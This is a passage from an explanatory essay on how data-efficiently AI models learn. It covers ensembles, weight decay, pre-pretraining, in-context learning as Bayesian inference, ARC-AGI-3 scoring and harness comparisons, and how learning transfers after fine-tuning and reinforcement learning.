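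The customer doesn't have to run all these models. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, when a 300-million-weight model wrote the text, a new model of the same size trained with it outperformed the first, even though the text contained no outside information. This seems to have provided some of the benefit of an ensemble with less computation.

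They also report a saving of 17.5 times on mathematics. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained, and continued its training on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the 73-billion-token run used another team's settings, which were poor. On 4 billion tokens, just updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%. A well-tuned run might have reached 39.2% with far fewer than 73 billion tokens. The 17.5 figure also leaves out the text used in Llama's original pretraining, so it measures only the saving in additional data and can't be compared directly with 5.17.

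A public competition has since gone further with ensembles. In the NanoGPT Slowrun, run by the research company Q Labs, entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that, within a few weeks of the start, an ensemble of ten models had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The ensemble had 18 billion weights in total, or 180 for every token of text. Chinchilla had one weight for every 20 tokens, so the ensemble was about 3,600 times larger relative to its data. The result fits Knoche's and Branwen's emphasis on the brain's size, although ten separate models with averaged predictions are not much like one large brain.

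### Savings that shrink against a better baseline

A researcher can get a large data-efficiency multiplier by comparing a new method with a weak one. This can happen unintentionally, as it did with diffusion language models. An ordinary model predicts text from left to right. A masked diffusion model, the common kind, learns to fill in words hidden at random, so it has different words to predict each time it sees the same sentence. Several groups found that diffusion models learned more than ordinary ones from repeated text.

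Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with models of 257 million weights trained on 100 million tokens. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. Most of the diffusion model's original advantage had come from the ordinary model's weak weight decay. The two may be equally good, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss.

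Hiding words did help somewhat on its own. When Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random words hidden, its loss fell a little further, about as much as if it had been given 1.3 times as much text. The improvement in loss grew from 0.006 in a model with 72 million weights to 0.03 in the largest models they trained, and it also appeared on computer code. The method roughly doubles the computation at each step.

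Pre-pretraining, which trains a model on artificial patterns before it sees any language, did worse. The aim is to give the model useful priors, such as a tendency to track which parts of a sequence depend on which. One source of patterns is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. The method's inventors reported that pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of these grids lowered a language model's perplexity by 5.7%. Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

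*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) repeated one of the original experiments and found that pre-pretraining gave an improvement of 5.4%. It then changed the scale of the random starting values in one part of the network. This improved the model that had never seen a grid by 9.0%, and the advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared.

Training first on grids, or on nested brackets that the model must close in the right order, still gave even the best-initialised models some advantage when they had only 50 or 100 million tokens of language. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, so that training on artificial patterns left less computation for language, pre-pretraining never gave a lower loss. Even with only 100 million tokens available, repeating the same text was a better use of the computation.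 The models also began to lose their skill at the artificial patterns as soon as language training started. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this, but it didn't significantly improve predictions of ordinary text.

This weakens one explanation of how people learn from so little, which is that they have a general readiness for structured sequences. If that readiness were what models lack, a few hours of training on brackets and grids might be expected to supply a good part of it. Such training supplies a little of it when models get about as much language as a child does. Better priors may exist, since nobody has tried more than a handful.

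A change to the network's design has also produced a modest gain. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) passed text repeatedly through a single layer instead of through a stack of different layers, as in a standard Transformer. The model can then do more computation on each word without extra weights that could be used for memorising. After training on 10 million words, the best version averaged 46.2 on three language tests, against 45.1 for the best standard model. The average peaked at sixteen repetitions and fell slightly with more. At 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million weights averaged higher than a standard one with 1.2 billion.

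In their tests of standard models, scores on grammar levelled off as the models grew, while scores on the properties of things, such as which animals have which features, kept rising across much of the range of sizes. A larger model can therefore learn facts more efficiently from the same text without getting better at grammar, so the data saved by increasing a model's size depends on what it is learning.

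### Do the savings multiply?

Together, these methods almost certainly reduce the need for data by less than a factor of about 190. That figure comes from multiplying the separate reductions, which are a factor of 7 from an infinitely large model, nearly 4 from four passes through the text, 5 from Kim's full recipe and 1.3 from hidden words. Multiplying them treats them as independent, but they overlap. Kim's figure already assumes infinitely large models, and the recipe it beats already used large models and repeated text. Even 190 is below 650, the bottom of the range for the gap between people and models in flexible abilities.

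Only some of these savings combine. Ensembles roughly doubled the savings Kim and colleagues got from large models with strong weight decay, and hiding words added some savings on top of strong weight decay. But most of the diffusion models' advantage came from reducing overfitting, which helped little once weight decay had already done so. I expect many future methods to overlap in this way, because overfitting is the main problem when a large model trains on a small amount of text.

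It is harder to say whether the savings survive at large scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found a more than fivefold saving each time. The learning curves for all three recipes were nearly equally steep, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and levelled off at similar losses. If that pattern continues, the saving will stay constant however much text there is. But each curve was fitted to only four points, and a training run of 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times larger than the largest of them. The benefit of cellular automata vanished after a much smaller increase in scale.

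The parallel curves are also disappointing, because Branwen's kind of discovery would make the curve steeper. A constant fivefold saving in data is useful, but it doesn't grow to a thousandfold when a company builds a bigger model.

Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Kim's largest single model had 7 weights for each token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 105 trillion weights, about ten times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos. A company would have to train several such models, making many passes over the text for each. For now, these methods make more sense where text is scarce and the training run is small, as with specialised material for one profession.

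### Saving data and saving computation

Reports of "more efficient training" often refer to computation, and a method that saves computation can use more data. The best-known example is Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, on a large range of tests. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation with a quarter of the weights and over four times as much text, so it was less efficient in its use of data. The compute-optimal diffusion models in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) use 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

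The NanoGPT speedrun, which inspired the Slowrun's name, measures only time. Entrants train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight graphics cards. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a fall from 45 minutes in 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, a 19-fold speedup. Some of the tricks help the model learn more from each token, but others, such as doing part of the arithmetic at lower precision, only make the hardware run faster. The 19-fold speedup therefore doesn't measure the rate of progress in sample efficiency.

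A separate track counts training steps, which is closer to counting data. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If every step uses the same amount of text, that is 2% less data. The agents could change little besides the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's weights in response to its errors) and its settings, which people had already tuned heavily.

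### Is frontier training getting more sample-efficient?

Nobody seems to have published how many tokens each year's best training method needed to reach the same loss on the same text, which would show how far the need for data has fallen. The public can see only how much text developers used, which rose from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These totals would look the same whether sample efficiency had not changed at all or had doubled every year and developers had used the gain to make better models.

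Patel's doubt that there has been much progress is therefore reasonable, but it can't be checked. We also can't infer much about the next few years from the missing trend, because until recently developers had more text than they had the computation to train on. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. This gives companies a strong and growing reason to look for methods that use more computation to train on less text. The first serious attempts, by a university group and a small competition, found that mostly decades-old techniques could cut the text needed by a factor of roughly four to ten. Knoche predicted something like this. It is hard to tell whether further gains will be more difficult to find.

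Some investors are funding attempts to cut the need for data much further. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million to build models that learn more like people. These models might not use gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in nearly all current training. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than today's models. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to use 100 times less data. In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026). In the article, a founder predicts that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to put to work in the economy,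 but the article gives no measurement of how much data the company has saved so far.

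## Learning from examples and experience inside the context window

In-context learning happens after training, with the weights fixed, whereas ensembles, weight decay and the other methods described above change the training itself. Current systems come closest to people in this kind of learning. In 2026, one system worked out a set of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human player.

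### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Transformers can do this because of attention, the part of the network that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what would help at this point in the text, the key for the kind of information a token holds, and the value for the information itself. The network compares token i's query with the key of each token j up to that point:

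score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₘ e^score(i, m)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over every token up to i. If one token scores 5 and three others score 1 each, the first gets about 95% of the weight. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Training fixes the rules that produce the three lists, but their contents depend on the text, so the same network can look up new information in each new prompt.

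Suppose a model has to continue the prompt "dax 3, wug 7, fep 2, dax", which matches invented words with numbers. In an early layer, one attention head adds to each token a record of the word before it, so the 3 now carries a record of "dax". In a later layer, another head looks for a token with a record of the current word, finds the 3 and makes it the likely continuation. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described such pairs of heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that the pairs form during a short stretch of early training, just when a model's use of context suddenly improves. In small models they showed that the pairs caused much of this improvement, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

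In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights of a simplified attention layer so that it performed one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. So besides copying, a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm on its temporary activations, at least for simple problems like fitting a straight line.

### Narrowing down the task

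A popular account treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. During pretraining, a model sees text from a huge number of tasks, such as translating, listing capitals or continuing a table. Given a new prompt, it behaves as if it asked which of those tasks would have produced this text:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

The first term on the right is the prior, which depends on how common the task was in training. The model's prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by these probabilities. Pretraining rewards this behaviour because the average is the best prediction when it's unknown which task a document contains. Xie and colleagues worked out the theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) and got small networks to learn in context by training them on artificial text with hidden topics.

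Suppose a prompt lists numbers between 1 and 100, and training has left the model with three candidate rules: the numbers are even, multiples of four, or powers of two. Fifty numbers fit the first rule, 25 fit the second, and seven fit the third (counting 1). Each number in the prompt is picked at random from those that fit the rule, with repeats allowed, so on each draw a particular even number has a 1/50 chance under the first rule, and a particular power of two has a 1/7 chance under the third.

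| Numbers so far | Even numbers | Multiples of four | Powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 16 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 16, 4 | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 16, 4, 64 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 16, 4, 64, 2 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

The first three numbers fit every rule, but they make powers of two more likely, because a random list of even numbers would rarely start with three powers of two. The fourth number, 2, rules out multiples of four. Over the four examples, the model's probability that the next number is 32 rises from 2.3% to 13.9%, while its probability for 10 falls from 1.8% to 0.07%.

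As with Knoche's game players, the result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the probability of "powers of two" had started at one in a million, four examples would have raised it to only 0.3%, and if it had started at zero, no number of examples would have raised it.

Real models don't match the Bayesian account exactly. If examples are drawn independently from one task, their order shouldn't matter, but Lu and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts* (2021) that reordering the same few examples could move a model from nearly the best known accuracy to nearly chance. A Bayesian learner that extends a list with its own guesses gains no new information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes found that the predictions of the language models they tested drifted.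 Some sensitivity to order may be sensible, since the latest sentence in ordinary text often matters most, but drift caused by a model's own guesses is harder to justify.

### Giving people and models the same material

Kalamang is a rare example of a language that a person and a model have both learned from the same book. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test of translation between Kalamang and English, scored by overlap with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

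The model and the human learned from the same data and translated into Kalamang about equally well, so the model's data-efficiency multiplier on this task was about 1. But the comparison includes only one human learner. The later finding also suggests that the two used the book differently. Models got almost all their benefit from the translated sentences, while a person would presumably study the explanations.

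In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni compared people with a small Transformer. Volunteers saw a few examples of invented words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for instructions such as "repeat three times". They then interpreted new combinations of the words and got about 80% right. The Transformer did about as well from the same examples and made some of the same kinds of mistake. However, it had first been trained on many similar puzzles in which the words meant different things each time. It learned from the new examples as efficiently as people did only after this extensive training had given it exactly the right prior.

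Pesnot-Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) also controlled the practice, training 530 people and a set of Transformers on the same rule-learning task in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. Both memorised answers when the training was repetitive, and found the rule and applied it to new cases when the training was varied. Seeing the varied examples first helped the people but not the networks. The experiment compares how the two respond to different mixtures of data, so it doesn't settle which needs less data.

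Researchers have also built tests from material that no model could have read. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes one from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, with 1,899 tasks that depend on material such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. Graders check each answer against an average of about 17 criteria. At the test's release in early 2026, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, but several much stronger models have appeared since. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that uses 405 sets of everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records instead of tidy documents. *CLBench-V* extends the idea to figures, tables and maps.

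These tests all give a model the material once and grade its answer. A low score could mean that the model learned little, or that it learned the rules but made a mistake in a long piece of reasoning. *Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated despite its similar name, tests whether a system improves over a series of tasks that share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game. The system can discover that structure only if it keeps what it learned from earlier tasks. The results are closer to a learning curve, which could show how much experience a system needs.

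### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles have the longest record of any test of this ability. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules involve simple ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. People spend about 30 seconds on each of these puzzles and about five minutes on each puzzle in the second version, where the puzzles require several steps of reasoning. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the second version, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

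The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that making language models larger barely helped. Scores rose only when systems began doing substantial work on each puzzle. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights to each puzzle, reached 53.5% in 2024. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, scored higher still.

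Progress on the second version took little more than a year. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 solved 37.6% of it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% of it and 97.5% of the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Some of that progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. Such a model may already have seen something close to each private puzzle, and so have little left to learn from the examples.

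### Unfamiliar games, scored by moves

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, which introduce new mechanics and then combine them. ARC Prize keeps 110 games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones.

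A player's score depends on how many actions it takes, because each action is a piece of experience. Thinking costs nothing. Write h for the human baseline on a level and a for the number of actions the AI took. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text beside it also says 1.15.) Later levels count for more. In a game with L levels, level l has weight l:

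game score = Σ l·Sₗ / Σ l

An uncompleted level scores zero, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes five levels out of six can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first visit. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count and capped each level's score at 100%. It changed both rules in April 2026 because one lucky run could set the baseline and one poor level could drag down the score of an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

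A single level can score above the human baseline, but a whole game can't score above 100%. Extra credit on one level can only make up for a weaker score on another, and it stops increasing once an AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A system that needed a tenth of the actions would get the same 100% as one that just matched the typical player, so the headline score cannot show superhuman learning. The underlying action counts can show it, but only up to the limit set by each level's shortest solution. If a typical person solves a level in 30 moves and the shortest solution takes 15, even a perfect player is only twice as efficient.

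ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person does much worse. On the 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

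### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would score about that much if it finished the first level of one six-level game in every ten, as efficiently as a human, and completed no other levels. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%.

Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth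 as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses a company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, on private games, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

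The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison for those two models is 62.7% against 7.8%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who object that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already accepted such settings in July, provided that they are open to all of a company's customers and were not designed for this test.

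The higher score seems more informative about how well a model learns, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning between moves also discards much of what the model has learned about the game. Human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best Standard result.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the typical successful player, and the count includes actions spent carrying out the solution as well as discovering it. This roughly twofold advantage is well short of the tenfold one that "far beyond human level" requires, and it covers one family of games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better.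 It had expected AIs to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Astra used a lot of computation to achieve this, which is the sort of trade-off Knoche expected. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Other developers caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. Scores this high probably come from each company's own settings, as Astra's 99.9% did, and shouldn't be read as progress from 62.7%. The test can no longer separate the leading models from each other, but it still separates them from weaker ones, even ones that do well on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of the second version but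 scored only 2.55% on the third.

### Did the models fail because they couldn't see?

Some people doubt that the early failures had much to do with learning. A participant in an online discussion argued that models mostly failed on ARC puzzles that had very large grids or that people also found hard, and that models would do worse on the games because a player has to follow a long series of frames. A language model receives each grid as a single sequence of thousands of numbers, so two cells that touch vertically are far apart in the text.

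This objection has good support for the first version of ARC. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as an image and trained a small vision network on ARC data alone. It solved 60.4% of the puzzles without any knowledge of language.

For the games, however, the evidence suggests that the models could read the grids well enough. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers had built after studying a few of the games. ARC Prize concludes that the model could read the grids well enough, but that doesn't quite follow, because a hand-made harness might do some of the reading. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses are better evidence. The game presents the same grids under both, so most of the difference must come from what the model could remember.

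### New concepts or old ones

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its context or only recognised tasks it had learned in training, and later experiments have tried to distinguish the two. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so some positive reviews were marked "negative". Accuracy barely fell. The models had apparently used the examples to recognise the kind of task, then relied on what they had already learned about reviews.

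A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported that this depends on model size. When every label in the prompt was reversed, small models kept answering as before, but the largest mostly adopted the reversed labels, learning a rule from the prompt that contradicted their training.

The clearest experiment used arithmetic, where researchers can control everything a model is trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained Transformers on lists of inputs and outputs, each following a linear formula drawn from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the model behaved as if no other formulas existed, and did badly when a list followed a new one. Once the pool passed a certain size, the model handled new formulas nearly as well as the standard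 statistical method for fitting a line. With enough variety in training, the model had learned a general procedure for tasks of that type instead of picking from the formulas it had seen, though it still wouldn't have learned a curve of a quite different shape.

The ARC games fit the same pattern. While it played, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the lengths of moving parts, the order in which to extend or retract them, and the coordinates of each control. The game's rules were new to Astra, but they involved the familiar ideas of rotation, length and sequence. ARC Prize deliberately builds every game from such ideas, and human players also combine ideas they already had. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra practised on in training, though ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

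The strict retrieval reading is therefore too narrow for the best current models, which can combine known ideas into rules they have never seen. It is still unclear how well they can learn when they lack the ideas themselves. A person can finish most ARC games in a few minutes, but a student needs years to learn quantum mechanics, because each concept depends on others the student has only recently learned. None of the tests above requires a model to build nearly as many new concepts on top of one another.

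## How far learning carries over to new tasks and lasts after deployment

Suppose two students each need 200 flashcards to learn the past tenses of 50 regular Spanish verbs. One memorises every form, while the other notices the pattern in the endings. They have the same n(e) on those verbs, so they look equally sample-efficient. But on the next 50 regular verbs, the first student needs about 200 more cards and the second needs almost none. Generalisation is a separate ability that a test on familiar material can't measure.

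Language models can also learn their training cases perfectly and still differ in how they answer new ones. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that European places got "crab" and Asian places got "zebra". They then fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places and tested them on the rest. Every model learned all its training cases, but whether it also gave the right animal for new cases, such as "crab" for Munich, depended heavily on which relation the animals stood for.

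A network represents "Paris" as a long list of numbers. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a weighted sum of those numbers could pick out the original answer. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with success on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92 in each model. The correlation stayed at or above 0.70 after they allowed for the size of the task, how common the places were in pretraining text and how well the model could recall the original facts. So a model can know a fact and still be unable to build on it. How far new learning spreads seems to depend partly on how pretraining arranged the old knowledge, though a correlation can't prove that this arrangement is the cause.

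### The same facts in the weights and in the context

A model fine-tuned on sentences that give a person's name and then a description often can't supply the name when given the description. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether the failure comes from storing the facts in the model's weights. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts about fictional celebrities either by fine-tuning or as text in its context, then asked it to match a description to one of four names. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose names it had been trained to produce. With the training set in its context, the model got nearly every answer right.

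The difference between learning in context and fine-tuning was smaller with a richer set of invented facts, where a model might read that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and have to infer that gruds are rony. Learning in context still did better on such inferences and on reversals, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the documents. The fine-tuned model also managed some reversals, probably because it could use related facts to reach the answer. A smaller version of Gemini drew some of these inferences better after fine-tuning than in context.

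In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern with an old experiment on rats. Rats that explore a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water, but go straight to them later when they need them. Training a network on "Plato taught Aristotle" trains it to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato", but not to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in the context, the network can use it to answer questions in either direction.

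The researchers then trained small Transformers that could also receive earlier training documents in their context. These models solved most of the held-out reversals, while ordinary ones solved almost none. But the relevant document was always among those supplied, whereas a deployed system would have to find it. The models also needed training documents that showed a fact and its reversal together, and solved only about 12% of the held-out reversals without them.

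Combining two facts is hard for a fine-tuned model too. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six small models facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, one fact might be that a certain protein is found in embryos, and another that a certain drug targets this protein. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required using two facts in sequence.

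Dai and colleagues copied the models' internal representation of the question's subject from one layer into another. Accuracy rose to between 18% and 54% with the best choice of layers. Copying added no information, so the models had stored the facts where their reasoning didn't use them. Finding the best layers requires checking the answers, so these accuracies are an upper limit and the copying isn't a practical method. But a training method based on the finding nearly doubled accuracy for one of the model families.

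Extra thinking also helps. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash to write down relevant facts from memory before answering. On two-step inferences it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its context. The habit carried over to a second set of facts that had not been used in the reinforcement learning. Pure reversals remained much harder, because the model had to think of candidate names and check each one against what it remembered, which fails if the right name never comes up. As Knoche would expect, computation made up for only part of the weakness in learning.

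Fine-tuning sometimes works better than learning in context. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial grammars from up to 1,024 example strings. Fine-tuned models were generally better at telling new valid strings from invalid ones, and the two methods did equally well on strings from a different grammar. In a smaller experiment by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, models learned an invented procedure for rewriting formulas. Learning in context did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Gradual changes to the weights seem well suited to learning patterns across many examples, and context to using a particular fact flexibly.

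A model may fail to reason with facts even when they are in its context. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that adding missing facts to the prompt helped some models answer encyclopaedia questions, but gave little or no improvement in code and mathematics. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites a task in which models had to infer distant comparisons from nearby ones. They succeeded when the nearby comparisons were stored in their weights, but struggled when those comparisons were given in context.

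### From mathematics to other work

Companies hope that what models learn from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code will carry over to work that is harder to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale. They trained the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

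| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |

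Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other skill in the table, but by less than the averages suggest. Huan and colleagues report an average score of 60.0 across science, programming, planning and medicine, but the four scores they list average 51.0, up from 30.2. Two thirds of that gain comes from the planning test. All the training methods they tried raised the planning score to between 65 and 70, so the original model may have done badly on the planning test partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Without planning, the average gain is 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

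The benefit also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has.

Suppose a model tries exhaustive search on 50% of puzzles, algebra on 30% and a diagram on 20%. Training on mathematics then rewards algebra and diagrams equally and eliminates exhaustive search. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the ratio of algebra to diagrams stays the same, so the model now chooses algebra with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. This doubles its chance of choosing the right strategy for a new task that needs algebra, but reduces that chance from 50% to zero for a task that needs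 exhaustive search.

The trained Qwen model's answers fit this account fairly well. It used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether longer training would produce others.

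Other studies found uneven transfer too. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with unfamiliar mathematics but had limited effects elsewhere, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly through training on those same tasks. Leading companies train on a far greater variety of tasks, which may produce broader skills, but they don't publish experiments like these.

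### Practice that nobody can repeat

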